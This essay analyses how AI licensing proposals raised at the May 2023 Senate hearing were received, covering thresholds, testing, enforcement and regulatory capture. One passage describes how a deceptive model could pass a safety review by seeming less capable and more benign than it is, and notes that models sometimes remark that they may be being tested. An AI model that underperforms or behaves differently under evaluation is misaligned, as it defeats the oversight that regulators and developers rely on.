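# How the AI licensing proposals from Senator Kennedy's 2023 questions were received

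## What the witnesses told Kennedy they would do

A government can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by requiring developers to hold a license, which it can withdraw, before they build or release certain AI systems. The United States already licenses activities such as banking and air travel. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, members of Congress discussed whether to license the most powerful AI systems too, and the chief executive of a leading AI company asked them to do so.

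The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing half a year after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it, with Josh Hawley of Missouri as the senior Republican. Three witnesses testified under oath. Sam Altman was OpenAI's co-founder and chief executive. Christina Montgomery was chief privacy and trust officer at IBM, which sells AI tools to businesses. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had founded AI companies and was a well-known critic of the current technology.

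According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the witnesses to assume three things. The first was that many members of Congress do not understand AI. The second was that this may not stop Congress from "plunging in with enthusiasm" and regulating in a way that hurts the technology. The third was that the AI community probably has a "berserk wing" that could, on purpose or by accident, use AI to kill everyone. He then asked each witness for two or three reforms, "if any", that they would make if they were queen or king for a day.

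Kennedy's assumption that Congress does not understand AI is a reason for it to hold back, while his assumption that the technology might kill everyone is a reason to act. His "if any" allowed the witnesses to recommend nothing, but they all recommended something.

### Montgomery: regulate the use

Montgomery began with transparency. When Kennedy asked what she meant, she said that companies should disclose the data they use to train a model and how the model performs, and should keep governing it afterwards. He asked who would govern it and under which rules. She answered that rules should apply to AI in particular contexts, and pointed to the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, which would outlaw some uses. Kennedy tried restating this as a law that permits some uses and forbids others. Montgomery said Congress needed to define the riskiest uses, then require impact assessments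 for them and protect training data.

The reasoning is easier to follow in her prepared statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (Montgomery, 2023). She compared AI to a wrench, which can be used to assemble a desk or an airplane. The rules for desks and airplanes depend on what people use them for, and hardly on the wrench. A chatbot that recommends restaurants would therefore face lighter rules than a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job. For the riskier uses, a company would have to assess its system's performance on bias tests and its other possible effects on the public, and attest that it had done so. She called it a "serious error" to regulate generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) apart from its applications.

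IBM's plan did not include a new regulator. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, written answers to senators dated 5 June, Montgomery (2023) preferred enforcement by existing agencies with technical expertise and wanted federal law to override state laws on the same concerns. After the hearing, Montgomery (2023) wrote in an opinion piece for The Hill that America has a "checkered history" of creating agencies and should make better use of those it has.

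Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, who spoke right after Kennedy, asked how a regulator could sort AI tools by use when the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Her objection is strongest for the danger Kennedy had raised, because a model that could copy itself onto other computers might be dangerous before anyone had chosen a use for it. Montgomery's disclosure rules would apply to the company that built such a model, but her written plan has no step at which the government could stop its release.

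### Marcus: review before wide release

Kennedy asked for three rules, and Marcus's first was a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration applies to new medicines. If a company is going to introduce something to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it." Kennedy called this a good suggestion but said he was not sure he agreed with it.

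He also proposed a nimble agency that would monitor systems after release as well as before, with authority to recall them. Finally, he considered current technology poor at behaving honestly and ethically, and asked for research funding for AI that can reason about what it is doing, instead of funding that only makes models bigger. Kennedy cut him off to leave time for Altman.

In *Replies to Senate Queries*, his answers of 13 June, Marcus (2023) described how a drug-style review of AI would work. A company planning a large-scale deployment would submit a safety case, an argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to release. Outside experts would evaluate it, much as academics review one another's papers, and could demand more data or further safeguards. Small research deployments would face very few requirements, perhaps "simple registration". Marcus said he was no expert in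 how to structure an agency, but suggested the FDA's organization chart as a starting point. A commissioner would have legal and operational support and oversee directors, each responsible for one form of AI, such as driverless cars, or one risk, such as cybercrime.

Marcus's review would work as a license in the sense used here, because a company could not release a system widely without approval. He called it a license himself, telling Hirono that a company must make a safety case "in order to get that license." In the written replies, he also recommends "licensing and watermarking" all AI systems so that courts can trace liability for harm. A complete list of systems and their makers might serve that separate purpose without the government approving anything.

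### Altman: license, test, audit

Altman's answer addressed the catastrophe in Kennedy's question. He said he would form a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", which could also revoke licenses and enforce safety standards. The standards would be based on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something seriously harmful. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. A model would have to pass specific tests before release. He would also require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency, who could say whether the model met the standards. Kennedy asked him to send the details, then asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such a system.

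Altman did not define his terms, and he sometimes ran them together. How much power the government gets depends on keeping them apart:

- **Registration** obliges a developer to tell the government about a system. The developer files the information and carries on. Officials learn that the system exists and perhaps what it can do, but they have no power to refuse it.
- **A license** obliges the developer to wait for a yes. The government can attach conditions to that yes and can later take it back.
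- **An independent audit** produces a finding: this model does or does not comply. Auditors cannot themselves keep a model off the market. Somebody with authority has to act on what they find, and in Altman's plan that is the licensing agency.

The witnesses also differed over which systems the government should regulate, though all three agreed that AI needed rules. Montgomery would have regulated AI according to its use, Marcus according to the number of people a system would reach, and Altman according to the power of the model. A modest chatbot with 100 million users would need Marcus's review but no license from Altman's agency. A simple program that screens job applicants for one employer might need neither but still fall under Montgomery's rules. An extremely capable model that a company keeps in its own laboratory would mainly concern Altman's agency.

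### One model under Altman's scheme

Altman described his licensing scheme piecemeal rather than as a procedure, in answers to several senators and in his written testimony and replies. Together, these give enough detail to follow an imaginary model, Heron, through the scheme.

Heron's developer first has to know whether Heron needs a license. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed Altman on this, pointing out that any law must define what it regulates. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though Congress would have to keep adjusting the figure, for instance lowering it as developers find more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on capability, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to write. When pressed for examples, he named a model that can manipulate a person's behavior or beliefs and one that could help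 create novel biological agents.

The choice of threshold matters a good deal to Heron's developer. It can estimate computing power in advance, because it has to plan for the chips, but it may not know what Heron can do until Heron exists. In his written testimony, Altman applied licensing to the development of models as well as their release. He did not address the possibility that, under a pure capability threshold, a company could need a license to build a model before anyone can tell that the model requires one.

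Suppose Heron is above the licensing threshold and the agency grants a license. The conditions could include a risk assessment before release and state-of-the-art security, both of which Altman mentions in his written reply to Kennedy. The developer trains Heron and tests it on a set of questions about making pathogens. Heron gives useful help on 4 percent of them, and the safety standard allows no more than 1 percent. (The figures are invented; Altman spoke only of "percentages of performance on question X or Y.") The developer can't release Heron yet. It adds safeguards that lower the figure to half a percent, the outside auditors confirm the result, and the company releases the model.

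Some months later, users discover a way around the safeguards. The agency orders a repair and the developer refuses, so the agency withdraws the license. Altman did not say whether a license would cover only Heron or the whole company. If it covered the whole company, the developer would lose Heron and could no longer build or offer anything else above the threshold. Earlier in the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that the risk of being "taken out of business" would be a good incentive, and Altman agreed that an agency should have that power, which points to a company-wide license.

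Heron would also have to be more advanced than anything OpenAI was selling at the time. Altman told Hirono that he wanted the licensing scheme for when models approached artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities at or above the human level), not for what models could do in May 2023. He did not know how long it would take to get there.

### Licensing before Kennedy's question

Kennedy's question drew out the compact three-part version of the plan, but Altman had already raised the idea of licensing. His prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), urged the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". The statement predates the exchange with Kennedy, although OpenAI's website dates it 22 June, five weeks afterward. Its references list web pages that OpenAI consulted on 14 and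 15 May, and Altman referred senators to his written testimony in his opening remarks. In those remarks he again proposed licensing, this time combined with testing.

The idea of an agency also came up early, when Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, asked which part of the government could respond to the risks. Marcus said the country probably needed a new Cabinet-level organization, because AI had too many risks and moved too fast for each existing agency to handle its own share.

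Graham, a South Carolina Republican who spoke two turns before Kennedy, did the most to turn these suggestions into a licensing agency. He pointed out that building a nuclear power plant requires a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for it. Graham then asked whether the simplest and most effective approach would be an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress." Altman said he would be enthusiastic about that, and Marcus said "Absolutely." By the end of his turn, Graham was recommending to the committee an agency that could issue licenses and take them away.

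Montgomery was the exception, but she opposed a new agency less firmly than Graham suggested. She said "I don't think so" when asked whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, but allowed that some tools might need a license. She told Senator Chris Coons of Delaware that existing regulators could act on present risks without the delay of creating a new one, and when he objected, she conceded that those regulators lacked money and legal powers. She later answered "Oh, absolutely" when Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether she could imagine a need for a nimble agency that monitored AI.

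Kennedy endorsed none of the plans, and the licensing agency was not his proposal. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he encourages the witnesses to be specific, expresses doubt about the drug-style review, and asks Altman for more information.

Altman (2023) answered Kennedy in writing on 22 June, in *Questions for the Record*. He supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. He argued that licensing is common where safety is at stake, as in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He also argued that disclosure would let officials see what was coming at the frontier of the technology, if the government kept the information secure. Kennedy had also asked which tests a model must pass, and Altman described OpenAI's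 own practice.

Altman's letter is more cautious than his earlier spoken remarks. It starts from existing laws that apply to AI and voluntary commitments by companies, and his answers to Kennedy mention neither a new agency nor the power to revoke a license. Altman also listed as open questions how to define the models that would need a license and how to avoid overburdening smaller firms.

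## Support for licensing and doubts that it could work

Altman's letter left the hardest parts of the scheme undecided, including which models would need a license. Several senators had welcomed the idea of a new agency at the hearing, and some wanted it to issue licenses.

Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, was among the most enthusiastic supporters. He concluded that Congress can't keep up with technology and that the country "absolutely" has to have an agency. He said Congress had created independent commissions before, when railroads were trampling on farmers' interests and when Wall Street had no rules. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he also takes up Graham's comparison with nuclear power and says AI systems should be independently tested.

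Booker and Durbin supported creating an AI agency but did not commit to licenses. Booker compared AI to the car, which rid New York of horse manure but brought road deaths and pollution, and which several federal agencies now regulate. Durbin called it historic that large companies were pleading for regulation. He regretted the result of the government leaving online platforms alone when they were new, and he hoped the country would create "a great U.S. agency" for AI.

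### Why supporters wanted approval in advance

Microsoft joined OpenAI in supporting licensing before the end of May 2023. Its blueprint for AI regulation called for licensing both large models and the data centers that host them, according to *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), a law review article by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, a mostly Stanford-based team of lawyers and computer scientists. Licensing the data centers would give the government a second place to check, since a developer without a license would still need somewhere to run its model.

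The fullest academic case came in July, from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, academics and think-tank researchers, and not all of them endorsed every claim. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues that frontier models are hard to regulate for three reasons. First, dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, and developers may not notice them. Second, nobody can reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use. Third, models can spread beyond the developer's control. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on several websites within a week.

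An agency that can only fine companies acts after they have broken the rules. Licensing lets an agency act earlier, and the threat of losing a license gives a company a reason to keep following the rules after release. Like Altman, Anderljung and colleagues point to other high-risk industries that already require licenses. They also cite a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent supported advance approval of certain AI systems by a regulator, and a later survey that put support at 70 percent. They quote Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organization RAND, who wanted a licensing regime that would stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability.

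Drug approval controls what a company may sell. For AI, Anderljung and colleagues thought the government might have to license development too. Thieves could steal a model before its release. Companies also use new models internally and test them on a small scale before release, and they might use a model to develop other products without ever releasing it. There are precedents for controlling research at this stage. American builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

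The paper endorses licensing more cautiously than Altman did in his answer to Kennedy. It presents licensing as one option, suitable only for the highest-risk AI and only if other approaches look inadequate. It says that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers more than the risk justified, and that governments should first invest in standards, tests and expert staff.

### Where to draw the line

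Altman had told Ossoff that computing power would be the easiest threshold to use and capability a more accurate one. Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, which depends on what a model can do, because better algorithms keep changing how much computing power a given capability requires.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) point out that the computing needed to train an image recognition system to the same level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. If the computing needed for some dangerous capability fell at that rate, a capability that first required 100 units would require little more than 2 seven years later. If Congress had set the licensing threshold at 100 units, a developer could then build the capability without a license.

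Altman proposed lowering the figure over time. That would keep the capability subject to licensing, but each cut would also bring in developers who could not have afforded to train such a model before. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, one of the most capable open models of mid-2023, could be trained on 384 chips in 60 days for less than a million dollars. They argue that once costs fall far enough, there will be too many developers to police, and licensing will have delayed the spread of such models by a few years at most.

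The threshold could instead rise as the industry advances. *Frontier AI Regulation* says some of its contributors preferred to cover only models that push beyond existing capabilities, such as those trained with more computing power than any model already in use. The agency would then always deal with a handful of companies. But models with a dangerous capability would no longer be covered once newer models had overtaken them. That is tolerable only if society has protected itself by then, for instance by having companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences.

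A capability threshold doesn't go out of date as a numerical one does, but it is hard to apply before a model exists. Anderljung and colleagues concede that nobody has a rigorous method for predicting whether a planned model will be dangerous. They suggest that regulators first filter models by computing power, then refine the filter as they learn which kinds of training produce which abilities. They say an expert regulator could also keep a list of dangerous capabilities, but they worry that the regulator would add to it over the years until it overburdened developers.

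Another question is what belongs on such a list. In one exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and got four candidate pandemic pathogens and advice on making them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia and concluded that regulating language models might miss the real source of danger, such as poorly regulated laboratories. Their comparison concerns the chatbots of 2023, so it can't show that later models add nothing. But it supports a rule Anderljung and colleagues had already proposed, that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model makes harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model.

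### What a model would have to pass

Kennedy asked Altman in writing for "a specific list of tests that a model has to pass" before release. Altman described how OpenAI decides, calling his description a snapshot of a process under constant refinement. A completely new model goes through extensive testing, and a small change to an existing model goes through only some of it. A safety board gives extra scrutiny to models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. OpenAI sometimes sets a numerical target, such as the share of outputs in a risk category that the model must refuse. At other times it asks whether its understanding of the risks has "converged" on a reasonably stable point.

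A company can rely on that kind of judgment, but an agency would find it harder because it has to treat applicants alike and defend its refusals, and the letter contains no fixed pass mark that it could adopt. Guha and colleagues explain why such a mark is difficult to find. Regulators can design a crash test for cars because they know how cars crash, but a foundation model has no particular task, and its developer may not know most of its eventual uses.

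Anderljung and colleagues would sort models into four groups instead of passing or failing them:

- If assessors find severe risk extremely unlikely, the developer can release the model without special restrictions.
- If they find no severe risk but remain unsure, the developer releases it under close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months.
- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, it releases the model with strong safeguards.
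- If nobody can reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, the developer does not release the model and should consider deleting it.

A license suits this because an agency can attach conditions to it, but someone still has to decide which group a model belongs in. The paper acknowledges that no robust set of tests for deciding this existed in 2023.

A more awkward problem is that the model may not behave normally during the test. Days after the hearing, the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* that people who fear superintelligent AI expect it to be good at deceiving humans, so it could presumably pass a drug-style review by seeming less capable and more benign than it is.

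Part of this worry is no longer just theoretical. During tests, advanced models now sometimes output statements that they may be being tested. This does not mean they are hiding anything, but it makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. Tests of dangerous capabilities are similarly lopsided. If testers get a model to help design a pathogen, they know that it can, but if they fail, the model may be incapable or they may not have found the right approach.

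Supporters can answer that a license doesn't have to rest on one examination. Anderljung and colleagues recommend repeating a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update. They don't define "large." Guha and colleagues regard this as a serious gap, because an update can change a model's behavior and the agency must specify when a developer has to apply again. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun to let makers of AI medical devices agree with it in advance on a plan for certain future changes. Such a plan is easier to write for a device with one purpose than for a general chatbot.

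American law limits what the tests could cover. Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar at the University of Colorado, told Lee that she was "a little perplexed" by Altman's proposal. She said courts would probably strike down any requirement for a license to generate political speech with AI, because it would unconstitutionally restrain speech before publication. A test for help with biological weapons is much further from political speech, but the other example Altman gave Ossoff, a model that can influence a person's beliefs, comes close to what Kaminski was warning about.

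### Whether an agency could keep up

The comparisons with drugs and nuclear power persuaded some senators, but the libertarian magazine Reason strongly objected to them. Its *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, published on the day of the hearing, calls the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission great models "if your goal is to stymie progress." It says that the commission nearly destroyed the nuclear industry through regulation, which led to more pollution and more deaths, and that a new drug takes 12 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to patients. It argues that slow approval kills more people than quick approval with occasional withdrawals.

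The 12 to 15 years include research and trials as well as the agency's review. Guha and colleagues cite a median review time of 10.1 months for standard drug applications in 2018, although researchers suspected that the FDA had sped up its reviews by accepting less evidence. Ten months would still be a long wait in AI, but OpenAI itself had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, its most advanced model at the time of the hearing. The argument about withdrawal also holds only if a mistake can be undone. Supporters of licensing worry about harms so large that acting afterwards would be too late. Delay matters less when the aim is to prevent such harms, so Reason's objection is much stronger for an ordinary chatbot.

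Blumenthal, who was sympathetic to regulation, worried more that a regulator would be weak than that it would be slow. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them." Anderljung and colleagues agree that expert staff are crucial. Guha and colleagues doubt that the government can hire and keep enough experts, and they expect the workload to grow as more developers reach the licensing threshold and existing licenses come up for renewal.

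### Who could ignore the license

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that malicious developers can train a model without applying for a license. The government could require data centers to report customers who use a lot of computing power, and Microsoft's plan to license data centers would make such reporting easier. But they argue that as training gets cheaper, the surveillance would have to become increasingly draconian and would need unprecedented international cooperation.

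At the hearing, Durbin had said that even a great American agency would have no power over "what's going to bombard us" from abroad. Altman replied that few companies make competitive AI chips and that the United States has power over them, so it could set standards that other countries would have to work with. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. Anderljung and colleagues add that a country's rules can apply to any model offered to people there, so a foreign company that wants American customers would have to comply.

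Licensing works for a company that runs its model on its own computers and sells access, because an agency can order the company to switch the service off. It works badly for open-weight models because anyone can download them, and the agency can't recall copies from thousands of private machines. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, compares the result to pirate radio in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). His agency once shut down a station made up of an ordinary laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He argues that "pirate AI" would be as easy to set up, because capable models are free and users can modify them.

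In 2024 Wheeler could still describe open models as smaller and less powerful. By late 2026 the best of them were only months behind the best closed models available to the public. Several come from Chinese companies, which an American agency could not force to wait for a license. If the gap stays that short, a license that binds only American companies would delay the spread of a new dangerous capability by months. Kapoor and Narayanan had allowed for a delay of a few years.

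A delay of months could still be useful if defenders used it to repair software or prepare for an attack. The United States would need an agreement with China or much tighter control of chips to get a longer delay. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin argues that no single country can control frontier AI, because dozens of countries are pursuing it, researchers publish their methods and computing power is for sale. He thinks it is far more practical for a country to regulate how people use AI within its borders, which is close to what Montgomery had told Kennedy.

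### Standards without a license

Wheeler called Altman's plan two-thirds of the right idea. He would keep the safety standards and the new agency but drop the license. The FCC had issued more than three million licenses to use the airwaves, and in his experience they ended up protecting the businesses that held them. He argued that any rule important enough to be a condition of a license should apply to everyone who offers AI.

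His model is the way the FCC treats electronic devices. The talking toy Tickle Me Elmo, for example, had to meet a limit on radio interference, but the FCC did not care how the manufacturer met it. For AI, industry, government and civil society would together write standards for effects such as fraud and discrimination, and the agency would approve and enforce them. These standards would cover the small developers that Altman's threshold leaves out. The approach is less convincing for catastrophic risks, because the effect a standard forbids may be the disaster itself, and someone running a pirate model can ignore a standard as easily as a license. Lee would have waited a year or two before passing any major law, and spent the time on research into AI's harms and on an agency to investigate weaknesses in computer security.

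Guha and colleagues examined licensing alongside three other tools and found that none of them is easy to put into practice.

| Tool | Technical difficulty | Difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers may be unable to collect the information | Officials need the expertise to ask for the right facts and verify them |
| Registration | The criteria may not match the risk | Many systems to track, evasion, and overlap between agencies |
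| Licensing | Standards are hard to write without knowing a model's use | Officials must approve, monitor and revoke, with too few experts |
| Auditing | Uniform criteria are hard to find | Auditors must stay independent of the companies they check |

Licensing requires the most from officials because they must decide each case before the developer can proceed. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), an earlier policy brief on the same research, therefore favors two lighter measures. Developers would report harmful incidents, and outside auditors would check developers' claims under government oversight. Officials could then learn about the risks without a large increase in staff.

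The brief also opposes the single powerful regulator that Wheeler wanted, arguing that it would duplicate or contradict the work of agencies that already oversee AI in their own fields. The best example is the FDA, which had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024. That experience would be valuable in regulating a model that reads X-rays, but it is less clear which existing agency would take charge of a model that can copy itself onto other computers, the danger Altman had described to Kennedy.

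## The objection that licensing protects large companies

Many critics of Altman's plan thought that licensing would benefit OpenAI. Marcus, Hawley and Blumenthal raised versions of this objection at the hearing, and academics, advocacy groups and a scientist at a rival company took it up over the following months.

Critics often made three claims without distinguishing them: that complying with a license is expensive, so fewer new companies enter the market; that an agency can come to serve the companies it should be regulating, which is known as regulatory capture; and that Altman proposed licensing to keep competitors out. Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’* said that Altman had "played a card from the big tech lobbying handbook", in which companies with a large market share suggest regulation that only makes entry harder for others. Gizmodo's *Congress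 gives Sam Altman a big kiss* observed that regulation can help a company by making entry expensive, and concluded that regulators had "bought into the grift."

Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. Even an honest agency can write a rule that only rich companies can afford. Rules from a captured agency can be so lax that complying costs nothing, which is bad for the public but doesn't keep start-ups out. A person's sincerity also doesn't determine whether the rule he proposes would protect his company or whether the public needs it.

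### What a license costs a small company

Suppose, using invented figures, that a license costs every developer $10 million a year in tests, audits, security and lawyers. A company that spends $1 billion a year would use 1 percent of its budget to comply, while one that spends $20 million would use half. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, warned in comments to Vice that OpenAI and Google could use licensing to slow down emerging competitors that lack the money and legal staff to comply.

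Waiting costs money too. If approval takes three months, the small company spends $5 million on salaries and computing in the meantime. The large company spends far more, but it has other products to sell while it waits.

Altman had anticipated this objection. When Welch asked the witnesses about the dangers of an agency, Altman said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't." He had told Ossoff that start-ups, researchers and open-source developers should be able to proceed under a different framework. He still wanted some regulation of them because he thought a smaller model could cause great harm.

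Suppose Congress exempts any developer that spends less than $100 million a year. A company spending $20 million would pay nothing for compliance. A company spending $95 million that wanted to spend $10 million more would lose the exemption and owe the full $10 million compliance cost, so the expansion would cost it $20 million. It might decide to stay small. The free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity made this argument in *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI*, published in the week of the hearing. It argued that a start-up that might be better than OpenAI would have no incentive to grow beyond an arbitrary size.

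Congress could reduce the jump in cost by phasing the duties in. If they grew steadily between $100 million and $300 million, a company at $105 million would pay a fortieth of the full compliance cost, and the same expansion would cost $10.25 million. Phasing in works for tests and reports, because an agency can require more or fewer of them, but not for permission, which a developer either needs or doesn't.

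Altman's threshold would also apply to models, not company budgets. A start-up could hire people and win customers without a license as long as its models stayed below the threshold. It would need one when it tried to build a model as powerful as OpenAI's best, which is when it would become a serious competitor.

Supporters of licensing can reply that no small company trains frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can afford to train them, that they do so only once or twice a year, and that compliance would cost them a small fraction of what development does. Altman similarly told Booker, who was worried about a few companies controlling the technology, that few would be able to train the most advanced models "just because of the resources required."

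This reply depends on the threshold rising as models get bigger, as the paper proposes. Altman had suggested that Congress might need to lower it as algorithms improved, and the license would then reach companies for which $10 million is a lot of money. Even if a license adds little to the barrier today, it could matter more later, because computing gets cheaper with time while legal work and audits may not. The cost objection was still current in July 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said that under newer certification plans, start-ups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb" than the leading companies.

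### Why a start-up might sell itself

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thought licensing could harm competition even if start-ups kept appearing. The day after the hearing, he called licensing a good way to "dig and fill a moat with crocodiles". Because the government would create the barrier, antitrust law could not remove it.

Gans argued that a successful start-up could either go through the licensing process or sell itself to a company that already has a license. He expected many to sell, at prices that would favor the buyer.

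Suppose a start-up has built a model worth $100 million to anyone allowed to release it. Applying for a license would cost $10 million, and the founders think there is a one in four chance it would be refused. On average, applying would leave them with $65 million (three quarters of $100 million, minus the $10 million). If an incumbent that could release the model under its existing license offered $70 million, the founders would do better to sell, and the incumbent would pay $30 million less than the model is worth to it.

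Altman's plan was unclear about whether every model would need its own approval. If so, the buyer would have to apply too. It might still have an advantage, because its staff would know the process and the agency would know the company, but the discount would be smaller. Gans's argument is therefore strongest against a license that covers a whole company.

Gans compared the likely result to the drug industry, where biotechnology start-ups depend on large pharmaceutical companies to get products through the FDA. The comparison suggests that start-ups can survive heavy regulation but lose their independence. He wanted cheaper licensing and disclosure procedures, and ideally a system in which developers register their models and pay for any harm the models cause.

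Altman saw one benefit in having few leading companies, since the government would have fewer to watch, but he told Booker that this was also dangerous and that consumers needed a choice. Marcus was more alarmed and warned of "technocracy combined with oligarchy", in which a handful of companies shape what people believe, using data that nobody outside those companies has seen.

### How companies could capture the agency

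Marcus named regulatory capture as a danger when Welch asked about the perils of an agency. He feared that the government would appear to act while "nothing really happens", leaving the public unprotected, and that the cost of complying would keep out "the little players."

Hawley said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and that this had been America's history for 100 years. He conceded that an AI agency might be different. Blumenthal, drawing on antitrust law, warned that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger" and exclude responsible competitors.

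An agency can come to serve an industry without being bribed, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. Depending on the industry for knowledge, tests or staff can be enough.

Lawmakers who do not understand AI turn to people who do, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that the dominant technology companies supplying this expertise have their own interests. Two of the three witnesses at the hearing worked for companies that sell AI. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute and a former adviser on AI at the Federal Trade Commission, called the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to grasp "a convenient narrative" that moves accountability from elected officials to the industry. Riedl likewise warned against believing that only AI companies know enough to draft and enforce the laws.

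The agency can then end up basing its tests on the industry's knowledge. Riedl feared that companies would "pick and choose" what they were accountable for and how officials assessed compliance. Altman's testimony somewhat supports this worry. When Hawley asked about a pause in AI development, Altman said that OpenAI wanted to build on the standards it had developed for releasing GPT-4. If an agency adopted those standards, even if they were good, OpenAI would already comply, while a competitor that tests its models differently would have to change its methods.

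Companies can also influence which subjects the tests leave out. In On the Media's *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, Will Oremus, who covers technology for The Washington Post, said that Altman did not invite some kinds of regulation, including limits on training with copyrighted work, disclosure of training data, and liability for harmful answers. His claim is stronger for training data, which Altman's three-part plan did not mention, than for liability, because Altman told Graham that companies should bear clear responsibility and told Hawley that clearer consumer protection laws would "definitely" be good.

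Staff hired from an industry can carry its views into an agency, and an official who hopes for a job at a company may be reluctant to offend it. Staffing came up in Kennedy's exchange with Altman. After hearing the licensing plan, Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules. "I love my current job," Altman said, and the room laughed. Kennedy then asked whether anyone else would be qualified, and Altman offered to send recommendations.

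Commentators interpreted the exchange differently. Fox News covered it under the headline *OpenAI CEO Altman politely declines job as top AI regulator* (Kasperowicz, 2023). Brooke Gladstone, the host of On the Media, compared it to asking the fox to guard the henhouse. Oremus wondered whether it still counts as regulatory capture if "they just hand you the keys".

Altman declined the job in Kennedy's hypothetical question, but his offer to recommend people for it shows how easily a company could influence an agency without running it. A regulator chosen from OpenAI's list might be excellent, but would owe the appointment partly to OpenAI. Refusing such help also has a drawback, because much of the scientific expertise that Blumenthal wanted an agency to have was at the companies. An agency could limit the conflict by making new officials sell their shares and barring them for some years from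 working for a company they had regulated, though strict rules would make recruiting harder.

AI companies and other groups both have reasons to capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts pressure from groups whose incomes AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities, media companies and the health care industry, which might want rules that keep AI out of their work. Americans for Prosperity feared that officials would use licenses to punish chatbots whose opinions they disliked.

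Both sides of the debate drew heavily on other regulated industries but offered little data about them. Hawley's reference to 100 years of captured agencies and Blumenthal's remark that there are five failures for every regulatory success were impressions. Gans gave no data on biotechnology. Americans for Prosperity noted that few of the largest technology companies are European, but that has many possible causes, and the EU's AI Act had not yet become law. Altman and the senators who favored licensing cited nuclear power and other industries but gave no figures on competition. Nobody at the hearing and none of these critics cited a study measuring how a licensing requirement had changed the number of new companies or how often agencies had become captured.

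### The dispute over Altman's motives

Kennedy also asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. "I'm doing this because I love it," he added. If he had nothing to gain from OpenAI's profits, he would have less reason to want licensing to protect them from competitors.

Some critics inferred Altman's motive from OpenAI's position. In an essay for Econlib, Samuel Crombie, a former Microsoft product manager, and Jack Nicastro, of the Foundation for Economic Education, argued that OpenAI had to earn returns for its investors, and could do so either by making expensive improvements to ChatGPT or by getting the government to reduce the number of competitors. They concluded that Altman was "practically courting policymakers for protection". The incentive to seek protection is a good reason for suspicion, but every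 leading AI company had it, and IBM, which also sold AI, had opposed a new agency.

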